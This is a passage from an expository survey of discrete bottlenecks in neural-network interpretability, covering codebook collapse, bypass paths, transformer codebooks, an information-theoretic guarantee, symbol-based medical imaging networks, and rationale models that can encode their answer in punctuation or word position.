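The loss of accuracy can be small. On a standard set of small photographs, the quantised network needed 4.67 bits per colour value to describe an image, compared with 4.51 for a similar network with continuous codes and 5.14 for an older method of training discrete codes. In another experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed each larger photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of symbols from a vocabulary of 512. The compressed versions used about 43 times fewer bits than the originals, and the rebuilt pictures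 looked only slightly blurrier. But each picture still took 1,024 symbols, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

### Collapse onto a few symbols

Networks trained in these ways often end up using only a small part of their vocabulary. With a codebook, training updates only the entries nearest to the sender's outputs, so an entry that starts far from them is never chosen and never moves closer. Something similar can happen with any vocabulary, because the receiver learns to interpret only the symbols it receives, and the sender then does better by continuing to use those.

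*Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, 2026) reports a severe case of symbols going unused. Fang added a Gumbel-softmax bottleneck with 64 symbols to a pretrained video network and trained it to name objects in a simulated world, using labels from a scripted teacher that was right 70 per cent of the time. In four of five runs, the network ended up using about 2.2 of its 64 symbols, so a channel that could have carried 6 bits carried at most about 1.1. Random guessing among the 36 labels would have been right 2.8 per cent of the time. If the labels are equally common, a receiver that gets one of two symbols can be right at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

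Fang tried a higher temperature, a lower learning rate, a limit on the size of the weights' effect and a bonus for using varied symbols. These remedies kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but accuracy never exceeded 9.2 per cent. Accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, with all 64 symbols in use, when Fang stopped training the bottleneck and fixed it as a random projection that assigns each input one symbol. In the full system, a table then records which label occurs most often with each symbol. The random projection is not fitted to the distinctions people want to make, so several kinds of object can share a symbol. In a test with 36 objects, splitting shared symbols into subgroups raised accuracy from 22.2 to 97.2 per cent.

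Fang's study shows that the obvious fixes can preserve the variety of the symbols without making them useful. But it tested only a few settings of one training method, in one small world, with unreliable labels. That is too little evidence for Fang's general conclusion that gradients from language labels cannot safely enter a discrete layer at all. Havrylov and Titov, for example, trained a discrete channel from end to end with high accuracy.

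Low codebook usage is also not always a failure. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks of 10,000 entries into a small language model and trained it on strings of digits. One codebook in the first layer used only 11 entries, but it apparently only had to register which of the ten digits had come up. Starting with fewer entries made the models less accurate, so entries that end up unused seem to help during training.

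Several newer designs protect against collapse. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, draw at random from the five nearest codebook entries instead of always taking the nearest. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, add noise to the sender's vectors and initialize the codebook from clusters in real data, so that every entry starts near some of the data.

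### Paths around the message

A network can contain a fully discrete bottleneck and still send most of its information around it. A *bypass* is any path by which information about the input reaches the output without passing through the message. The loan network has no bypass, and neither does any classifier split into two halves connected only by the message, as some networks for medical images are. If the bank also gave the receiver the applicant's postcode directly, that would be a bypass, and the letter would still affect the decision but might no longer account for it.

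Some tasks require a bypass. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, for instance, the receiver has to see the photographs to choose between them. In Chang and colleagues' system, a language model writes a short series of learned symbols, instead of reasoning in words, before it answers a maths problem. The problem stays in the model's input while it writes the answer, so the answer does not have to depend on the symbols.

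Other bypasses are added to make a network easier to train. Garg and colleagues fit a codebook between two layers of an already trained language model, and train a decoder to predict the later layer from the chosen codebook entries. The decoder also has access to the unquantised vectors, which they describe as a residual connection around the bottleneck, so a good prediction of the later layer does not prove that the symbols carried the necessary information.

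### Discrete memory in a game player

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, put bottlenecks into networks that play Atari games. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning they keep a memory vector and update it with every new screen. The researchers first trained an ordinary network with continuous memory. They then trained two small autoencoders, one to compress the memory and one to compress the features of the screen, using units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Finally, they inserted both into the network and, if the score had dropped, trained it further to match the original network's choice of actions.

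The result is a *finite-state machine*. The current state and screen symbol determine the next state, and each state has one action attached. No other information can bypass the symbols and affect the action. The researchers recorded which states and symbols occurred in play, tabulated the transitions, and merged states that behaved identically. In one Pong network, this reduced 373 states to 3.

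On artificial tasks for which the smallest correct machine was known, the procedure recovered that machine in 11 of 12 configurations. On the games, the cost varied widely.

| Game | Original score | Score with discrete memory | States after merging | Screen symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
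| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The small machines revealed things that were hard to see from watching the games. In Pong, each screen symbol leads to the same state whatever came before, so the network does not use its memory. Bowling has only one screen symbol, so the network ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves.

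Discretizing the network cut its Breakout score by about half because the discrete version never pressed the fire button, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board. This situation is rare, and the autoencoders had been trained on too few examples to reproduce it accurately. Koul and colleagues were also unable to train good discrete networks for Atari from scratch, so the method depends on having a continuous network to copy. They had a complete account of how the symbols produced the actions, but had not yet worked out what the symbols stood for in any of the games.

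### Codebooks inside a transformer

Language models are harder to restrict to passing information through discrete symbols. They are built on *transformers*, which keep a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. *Attention heads* fetch information from other tokens, and *MLP blocks* process each token separately. Whatever a layer doesn't change carries on to the next one.

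Tamkin and colleagues placed codebooks on the outputs of attention heads, MLP blocks or both, just before these outputs join the residual stream. Each codebook replaces a vector with the sum of the k entries most similar to it. With 10,000 entries in the codebook, choosing one entry carries up to 14 bits, choosing eight carries up to 91 and choosing a hundred carries up to 804, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary vector.

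The stream itself stays intact, which makes training easier but lets information bypass every codebook. In the language models that Tamkin and colleagues studied most closely, only the attention heads had codebooks, so the MLP blocks could still write to the stream without restriction. The codebooks also have a large combined capacity, even though each one is a narrow bottleneck. Their larger model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and each head contributes eight entries. That makes 384 codebooks and up to about 35,000 bits per token, more than twice what a single ordinary vector holds.

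Using only one entry from every codebook made a model much less accurate. Tamkin and colleagues trained small models on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, where only certain steps were legal. An ordinary model produced legal steps 96.8 per cent of the time. A model using one entry from each codebook, on both attention and MLP blocks, did so 63.7 per cent of the time, and it took 128 entries per codebook to bring this back to 95.8 per cent.

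On Wikipedia text, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 50.5 per cent of the time without codebooks and 46.7 per cent with eight entries per attention head. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did as well as the larger model with codebooks. The codebooks also slowed the larger model by 69 per cent, or 51 per cent with a faster search for similar entries.

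In return, the entries had clear effects. In the models of the artificial machine, swapping entries that stood for particular states made the model predict as if the machine were in the other state. In the Wikipedia model, activating entries associated with football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5 to 95 per cent. But in the artificial task, swapping the entry in one MLP layer had a much smaller effect than swapping it in all of them, because the network kept the same information in several places and the stream carried the unchanged copies past the altered one.

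### Discrete choices of continuous numbers

Some recent transformers make only part of the computation discrete. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which replaces the residual stream's mixed vector with a list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position. Each MLP block picks two numbers from the list, computes a third from them and adds it to the list. Training makes the choices of numbers and positions discrete by lowering a temperature from 10 to 0.1.

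The researchers can then turn the network into a short program. They check whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous number", and search for a formula that matches each MLP block. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, they recovered

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is exactly right. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. On one physics task, accuracy was only 2 per cent.

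The network makes a discrete choice of which number to read, but the number itself is continuous, so L · log₂(V) does not limit how much information it carries. The final output is also a weighted sum over the whole list, including the original inputs. These paths can be inspected, so they harm an explanation less than a hidden bypass would, but they are not a narrow channel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up expressive power for readability, and tasks that combine information from many positions may need networks whose depth grows with input length.

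Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, train larger networks, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP block, they add a bottleneck that replaces the block's input with a weighted sum of 48 features from a very large dictionary. Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so they use a fixed formula to compute each feature's direction from its index. In early experiments, up to 90 per cent of the features fell out of use. They solved this by adjusting each feature's score by its own running average and spread.

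Here too the choice of features is discrete and their weights are continuous. Mack and colleagues correctly point out that nothing can influence an MLP block without appearing among its features. But the attention heads still read the full residual stream, which also passes around every bottleneck. The researchers also tried putting bottlenecks in front of the attention heads. These models predicted text about as well, but their features were harder to interpret.

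The main drawback is the extra training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary model to reach about the same loss, and a smaller one needed 9.4 times as many. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long. Mack and colleagues estimate that their larger models cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as ordinary models of similar ability.

### A large model with continuous concepts

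These drawbacks look large compared with those of Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues built it to explain its outputs by named concepts as well as by input words. An automatic pipeline extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A concept module between the main network and the output layer represents each token's vector as a sum of concept directions. Because the output layer is linear, each concept's contribution to the score of each possible next token can be calculated exactly.

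The module accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters. On standard benchmarks, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The models also differ in data and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training smaller models with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of compute. The penalty from adding the module was small and did not grow with scale.

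But Steerling-8B gives each concept a continuous weight, so it has no discrete bottleneck and avoids the zero gradients that made all the methods above necessary. Its concept layer also has a residual, which carries information that the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction passes through the concepts and less through the residual, but the residual can still carry information.

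Steerling-8B is therefore good evidence that a large language model can include named concepts in its computation with a modest loss of performance, but we can learn little from it about the loss when only symbols are allowed through. The transformer with the strictest codebooks in these experiments was a small one trained on digits, and it lost a third of its accuracy when each codebook could pass only one entry. Nobody has reported how much performance a model with 8 billion parameters and no residual would lose under the same restriction.

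## What does a discrete bottleneck guarantee about the explanation?

In return for accepting these drawbacks, the designer of a strict bottleneck gets a guarantee that has a short proof and depends only on the network's architecture, so it holds whatever weights training produces.

### The proof

Let X be the input, M the message and Y the output. If the receiver's only input is the message, the probability of each output depends on the message alone:

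p(y | m, x) = p(y | m).

So once we know that a loan file produced an A, reading the file will not help us predict what the receiver does. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, and I(X;Y|M) is the same quantity for someone who already knows M. With no other path from input to output,

I(X;Y|M) = 0.

Any two applicants whose files produce the same letter therefore get the same decision, however different the files are.

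There is also a limit on how much information about the input can reach the output. One can split the information that the input and message together provide about the output in two ways:

I(X,M;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y|M) = I(X;Y) + I(M;Y|X).

The term I(X;Y|M) is zero and I(M;Y|X) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at most I(M;Y). This is the *data processing inequality*: processing a message cannot add information about the input that the message lacked. Two more steps complete the bound:

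I(X;Y) ≤ I(M;Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ L · log₂(V).

The output can carry no more information about the message than the message's entropy, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible messages. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same inequalities to estimate how many bits a designer must communicate to specify a safe goal for an AI agent. If messages can be any length up to L symbols, the length also carries information, but this raises the maximum by less than 1 bit.

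Suppose the bank uses the letters A, B and C for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of files. The entropy of the message is 1.49 bits, slightly below the maximum of 1.58 for three letters. If the receiver approves only the As, the decision carries 1 bit. The remaining 0.49 bits distinguish B from C, which does not affect the decision.

The bound limits how much information passes through the bottleneck, but not what the information is about. For example, a single bit could encode either whether an applicant has a steady income or the applicant's sex.

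### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that no information bypasses the bottleneck and that the message consists of discrete symbols when the network is in use. For the message to serve as the explanation, people also have to see all of it.

An experiment in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* illustrates the effect of a bypass. The sender's input was an eight-bit number. It sent one symbol to the receiver, which also got some of the bits directly and had to output the whole number. When the receiver got five of the bits directly, successful pairs used messages with an entropy close to 3 bits, the minimum for the task. The output contained all 8 bits, so the message could account for only about 3 of them.

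When the receiver had all eight bits, it did not need the message, yet the messages still carried considerable information about the number. Shuffling the messages so that they no longer matched the inputs did not worsen the receiver's performance. Anyone who compared the original messages with the inputs would have found a clear relationship and could have mistaken it for an explanation of the output.

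Training can make a network depend on a bypass that it doesn't need. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, studied *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as "grey hair", and then pass those predictions to a receiver that computes the output. Many versions add a bypass around the concepts to recover lost accuracy. Debot and Marra replaced the bypass signal with one that did not depend on the input, and measured how often the output stayed the same. In models trained only for accuracy, the output often changed, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient and some of the receivers were flexible enough to do without the bypass.

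Training with a penalty for outputs that depend on the bypass reduced the problem. One model judged from photographs whether a person was young. The most accurate version with the penalty was right 84.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84.94 per cent without it, and its largest weights shifted from the bypass to concepts such as grey hair.

Making the receiver easier to read can make a model rely more on a bypass. If the output should be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two concepts can compute it. A model with a linear receiver then has to pass combinations of the concepts, or the answer itself, through the bypass. The receiver's weights are readable, but some of them apply to signals that nobody can interpret. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out the extreme case, in which a model ignores its concepts entirely and changing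 them by hand has no effect.

The second requirement applies only when the network is in use, so a network can train on mixtures of symbols and still satisfy it by later sending pure ones. In the number game, for instance, the sender always sent its highest-scoring symbol at test time. A sender that draws its symbols at random also satisfies the requirement, but the same applicant might then get a different letter and a different decision on a second run.

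The third requirement becomes harder to meet as messages get longer. If the message is one symbol from a vocabulary of 100, anyone can run the receiver on all 100 symbols and write down the outputs. The resulting table describes the receiver completely, even if the receiver is an opaque network. A message of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^40 forms. At a billion rows a second, writing out that table would take more than 10^23 years. The message would still determine the output, but people would have to experiment on the receiver or apply an attribution method to the symbols to find out which of the ten mattered.

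### A tumour segmenter with two bypasses

In 2020, researchers at General Electric built several medical-imaging networks in which a sender passes symbols to a receiver. They offered the symbols as an alternative to saliency maps and similar methods, whose results they considered hard for medical experts to interpret.

Santamaria-Pang, Kubricht and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Emergent Language Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Model Interpretability*, trained one of these networks to outline tumours in brain scans from 110 patients. It starts with a U-Net, a standard network for marking regions in medical images. A sender turns the U-Net's output into a message, which in the best version has ten symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. A receiver then produces a second output. If the tumour outline depended only on the ten symbols, at most about 133 bits of information could reach it.

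But the network computes the final outline from both the receiver's output and the U-Net's output. The U-Net can outline tumours without any message, so the final outline can largely bypass the message.

The receiver doesn't read the symbols directly either, but takes as input the sender's last *hidden state*, a vector of 1,024 continuous numbers that the sender updates with each symbol. Because the sender starts from the features of the scan, this vector can carry details that are missing from the symbols. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues note that the vector is deterministic when the network is in use, since they switch off the random noise, but its values are still continuous. At 32 bits per number, it could hold up to 32,768 bits, about 250 times as many as the message.

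The proposed readings also leave out most of the message. In one patient, for example, messages beginning with 657 or 653 occurred with normal tissue and those beginning with 8584 occurred with a tumour, whatever symbols followed.

The best version scored 90.0 for overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match, compared with 81.4 for a previously published U-Net. Four other combinations of message length and vocabulary size scored between 78.8 and 89.3. The comparison cannot show that the symbols caused the improvement, because it could have come from the new network's additional layers or from the bypasses.

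Santamaria-Pang and colleagues then tested how well a single symbol in the message predicted facts about the scan. For the presence of a tumour, the best symbol had a pseudo-R² between 0.27 and 0.67, depending on the version. This measure is 0 when the symbol predicts no better than the overall frequency of tumours does, and 1 when it predicts perfectly. The symbols predicted the tumour's grade much less well, with a maximum pseudo-R² of 0.09.

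These figures describe how the symbols relate to the scan, so they don't show whether the symbols affected the outline. The version with the best outlines had a pseudo-R² of 0.48 for tumour presence. A version with 20-symbol messages had a higher pseudo-R² of 0.59, but an overlap score of only 81.5. The researchers do not report changing or shuffling the symbols to see whether the outline changed, as the number-game experiment did.

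The group used the same wiring in a network for outlining COVID-19 infections in lung scans. *Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Interpretation of COVID-19 Lung Infections* (Chowdhury, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes attaching a sender and receiver to three different base networks, each time combining the receiver's output with the base network's. The bypass is easy to miss in a summary. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021), a review of interpretability methods, reports that the tumour network's receiver generates the outline from the symbols, but does not mention the bypass.

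### A classifier with one symbol

Another GE network has no such bypass. Chowdhury, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent symbolic language based deep medical image classification*, trained a classifier to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The sender is a 50-layer image network that produces one symbol from a vocabulary of 100, which can carry at most 6.6 bits. The receiver, a small network, gets only this symbol. The guarantee holds only if the researchers turned the mixtures used in training into single symbols at test time, and the paper does not specify a method for this.

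Only five of the 100 symbols occurred in the test images, so the part of the receiver that mattered fits in a five-row table.

| Symbol | Receiver's output | The researchers' suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Effusion | One extent of effusion |
| 85 | Effusion | Another extent of effusion |
| 88 | Effusion | Uncertainty, or a wrongly labelled image |
| 66 | No effusion | Nothing obscuring the lungs |
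| 73 | No effusion | Something obscuring the lungs |

The first two columns are a complete and faithful account of how the network got from symbol to diagnosis. Running the receiver on the other 95 symbols would extend it to every possible input. The third column is far less certain because it is based on looking at sample X-rays for each symbol. Chowdhury and colleagues phrase most of it as possibilities.

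The network classified 77.35 per cent of 234 test images correctly with the bottleneck and 73.07 per cent without it. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck helped by preventing the network from fitting accidental features of the training images. But the gap is only ten images, and each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. In a second experiment, the network classified cells by four protein markers and scored 97.07 per cent with the bottleneck and 98.20 per cent without it, a difference of two cells out of 171.

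It's plausible that the bottleneck hurt performance so little here, because a choice between two diagnoses needs at most 1 bit and a choice among four markers at most 2. One symbol from a vocabulary of 100 is more than enough for either. A language model, by contrast, has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

The cell classifier used four symbols for its four classes. To reach 97 per cent accuracy that way, the receiver almost certainly had to assign each symbol to a different class, which makes the symbol just another name for the output. With a deterministic receiver, the entropy of the message splits into two parts:

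H(M) = H(Y) + H(M|Y).

The last term is the information that the message adds for someone who already knows the output. For the cell classifier, it is zero. The explanation "The network chose this class because the symbol was 47" is faithful, since changing the symbol would change the class, but uninformative. The X-ray symbols can add up to 1.6 bits when the output is effusion and up to 1 bit when it is not.

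Networks may normally use few symbols per class. In another experiment from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, networks with 1,024 available symbols sorted images of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes. The entropy of their messages tended to stay close to the minimum needed to identify the class. The researchers think the sender classifies the image and sends the label, although it could have described the image and let the receiver classify it.

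### The sender is still unexplained

The equation I(X;Y|M) = 0 does not describe how the sender chose the message. In the X-ray classifier, the receiver is a lookup table, and nearly all the difficult computation happens in the 50-layer sender. A doctor therefore can't learn from the bottleneck why this X-ray produced symbol 85.

Chowdhury and colleagues used an attribution method to explain the symbols. The method is *neuron conductance*, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. It follows the same path from baseline to input as integrated gradients, but counts only the part of the gradient that passes through a chosen unit u inside the network:

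Condᵘ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) · (∂u/∂xᵢ) dα.

The sender in the cell classifier had 28 inputs, seven measurements for each of the four markers. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the conductance scores over the test cells and concluded that each symbol depended on the measurements of the right marker. This result is sensible, but the bottleneck was supposed to make this kind of evidence unnecessary. The conductance scores depend on the choice of baseline, which the paper does not report. Choosing a symbol also has no useful derivative, so a gradient method has to use the sender's continuous scores or a smooth substitute for the symbol.

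Dhamdhere and colleagues tested their method, conductance, on a photograph classifier, where it had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the output when they removed a unit. Multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient gave a higher correlation, 0.92, although they argue that the test favours that method. They also concede that when an importance score looks odd, it is very hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Chowdhury and colleagues had only 28 inputs, so a more direct test was available to them: change one measurement at a time and see whether the symbol changes.

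Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has a similar gap, because its concept layer does not show which input words mattered. Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to find those words, with the mask symbol as the baseline. They argue that the model is well trained on the path from the mask to the actual word. This is true of the path's two ends, because training either masks a word or leaves it intact. But the points in between are blends of the word and the mask, which the training they describe does not include.

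### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable: agreement, validity, *nativeness*, *interpretation* and *coverage*. They also apply the first two to saliency methods. They group the five conditions under two headings, which correspond to the bank's two claims about its letter. Nativeness, agreement and validity make up *causal faithfulness*, meaning that the explanation correctly describes a variable's role in producing the output. Interpretation and coverage make up *semantic faithfulness*, meaning that the human description fits the variable and that the variables people can interpret account for enough of the output.

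| Condition | Requirement | Does a strict discrete bottleneck meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation | Yes |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | Yes, if the receiver is simple enough to tabulate |
| Validity | Training covered that kind of intervention | Only for messages that occurred in training |
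| Interpretation | The human descriptions of the variables are accurate | No |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Yes for the symbols, but not necessarily for the glosses |

A complete table of the receiver's output for every possible input gives perfect agreement, because one can look up the outputs for the old and new symbols and know the effect of an intervention before making it. Steerling-8B also gives perfect agreement, because one can calculate the effect by adding up its concepts' contributions. Neither method works for a receiver that processes ten symbols through an opaque network, so nativeness can hold without agreement.

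A substitution test can be invalid even when the message is a single symbol. Replacing symbol 20 with 66 in the X-ray classifier is a fair test if both were common in training. But if the sender never used symbol 5, the receiver was not trained to handle it, and its output for that symbol would be little evidence of how it normally works. This problem is more likely with longer messages, because changing one symbol can easily produce a sequence that the receiver has never processed.

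A strict bottleneck has no residual, so the message accounts for the entire output. This gives it better coverage than Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has both a residual and concepts that it learned without human labels. Madsen and colleagues count labelled and unlabelled concepts together when they measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts. A model could therefore score close to 100 per cent while most of its predictions depended on concepts that nobody has named. A bottleneck whose symbols have no glosses has the same weakness.

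Interpretation has to come from outside the architecture. Guide Labs tries to provide it by labelling the training text with concepts and penalising the model when its concept scores do not match the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues had labels only for the diagnoses, not for the symbols, so nothing in the training tied symbol 73 to an obscured lung. If that reading is wrong, no experiment on the receiver would reveal the mistake, as with the bank's swapped glosses.

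## Can the symbols pass on the answer instead of the reasons?

A sender that can reduce a fifty-page loan file to one letter can probably also decide whether to approve the loan. Suppose the bank's sender makes that decision using everything in the file, including the applicant's postcode, and sends A whenever the decision is to approve. The receiver still approves exactly when the letter is A, and the proof about the bottleneck still holds. But A now means "approve", so the bank's explanation amounts to "the network approved the loan because it had decided to approve the loan". The cell classifier with four symbols for four classes almost certainly worked this way.

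It is hard to notice that symbols are passing on the answer when they are arbitrary, because one letter looks as reasonable as another, but easier in *rationale models*, whose messages are words taken from the input.

### Messages made of the input's own words

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the design that most later rationale models build on. A *selector* reads the whole text and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A *predictor* receives only the kept words, called the *rationale*, and computes the output from them. The selector is the sender, the predictor is the receiver, and the rationale is the message.

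Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Both networks learn together to minimise

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where y is the true rating, ŷ is the predictor's estimate, and zₜ is the 1 or 0 for word t. The first term rewards accuracy. The second charges λ₁ for each word kept, and the third charges λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. In one of their examples, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". These six adjacent words cost 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while six scattered words would cost 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. With λ₂ at twice λ₁, as in their main tests, the totals are 10λ₁ and 30λ₁.

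Lei and colleagues trained the model on beer reviews whose writers had rated look, smell and palate separately. They tested it on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For look, 96 per cent of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 81 per cent for words chosen by attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80 and 65 per cent. The selector had learned to find the right topic, but the test would count even a comma as correct if it came from the right sentence.

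### How training can reward a code

A single comma incurs a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 5λ₁, half the penalty for the phrase about the beer's colour. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector able to classify the text itself can exploit this by keeping a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor learns the code and makes accurate predictions from the shortest possible rationales. They call this *degeneration*.

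The explanation is still causally faithful, because replacing the full stop with a comma changes the prediction from positive to negative. But the selector determines the prediction, and the punctuation mark only encodes it.

The selector can also encode the answer in the position of the word it keeps, whatever that word is. Many designs blank out the dropped words without closing the gaps, so the predictor can see where the kept word was. The beer reviews average 145 words, and the position of one word among 145 can carry log₂(145), or about 7.2 bits, while a positive or negative verdict takes only 1 bit. For example, the selector could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one.

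Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in images of handwritten digits. They used L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and a predictor together, and allowed it to keep only one of each image's 784 pixels. It identified 96.0 per cent of the digits, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that received the whole image. They then gave the selected pixels to a separate network trained on images with random pixels hidden. This network identified only 11.4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The pixels themselves contained almost no evidence about the digit, so L2X's predictor must have used their positions.

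They also proved that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature per input.

The evidence from text is less direct. When Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design to produce very short rationales for reviews of a beer's appearance, it tended to keep colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others "negative". Accuracy with these rationales was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent with the full text. They did not test directly for such a code, and drinkers may prefer some colours. A reader couldn't tell whether a colour word was a code or a real reason, since colour is a sensible basis for rating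 a beer's appearance.

### An opponent that reads the leftovers

A selector that keeps only a comma leaves all the real evidence behind. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector pays an extra penalty of

max(L_p − L_u + h, 0),

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_u is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin set in advance. If the selector drops "pretty gross" and sends a comma, both networks predict well, the two losses are about equal, and the penalty is about h. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to take the informative words away from its opponent, which means putting them in the rationale.

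Yu and colleagues also built a selector that explicitly classifies the full text first, then uses the predicted label as an extra input when choosing words. They tested both selectors with and without the opponent on reviews of appearance, with rationales of about eight words.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
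| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that classifies first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that classified first was almost as accurate as a network reading the full text, which scored 87.1 per cent. Yet it left out more of the evidence than random selection did, so its rationales must have passed on the verdict in some other way. The opponent removed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

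But the unselected words still allowed 73.6 per cent accuracy, whereas a network with no text would score about 51 per cent. Some of this difference is unavoidable if a review repeats its opinion more often than eight words can cover. The penalty also forces only the selector to include evidence, and does not force the predictor to use it. For example, a rationale could contain "pretty gross" and a comma, and the predictor could respond only to the comma.

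### What readers assume about the selected words

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask why a comma is a bad explanation even when the prediction depends on it. They answer that people read an intention into highlighted words. People may take the highlights as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing what the decision needs, or as evidence, chosen after a decision to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this *social attribution* and distinguish it from the causal claim that the highlighted words led to the output. In their view, both the social attribution and the causal claim have to be correct.

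A rationale model guarantees neither that its highlights are a summary nor that they are evidence for the predictor's decision. The selector learns from the same labels as the predictor, so it may decide on an answer before choosing the highlights, in which case they are not a summary. They are not evidence for the predictor's decision either, because the predictor decides only after receiving them.

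To see whether real models might be using codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a model's decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any words. On film reviews, where chance was 50 per cent, it correctly predicted 69 per cent of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' design and 54 per cent for a design that trains the selector and predictor separately. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern. If critics tend to put their complaints at the end, for example, a selector that wasn't using a code would also produce a pattern that helps predict the decision.

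Their most troubling case involves no code. In an invented review, someone finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate rationales written by people, who would not give "Iran" as a reason. The selector decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", which the predictor correctly treats as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the selector's choice and therefore the prediction, although "Iran" never appeared in the rationale. Training on human rationales would remove the commas but make this failure harder to detect.

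Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then picks words, and a final step checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. Readers can correctly take the highlights as evidence, and accuracy does not suffer. But the words are no longer a bottleneck, since the full text determines the output. The check shows that the words are sufficient for the prediction, but not that the model relied on them. The payslip was sufficient in the same way in the file where a bank statement also proved the income.

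### Explanations written as sentences

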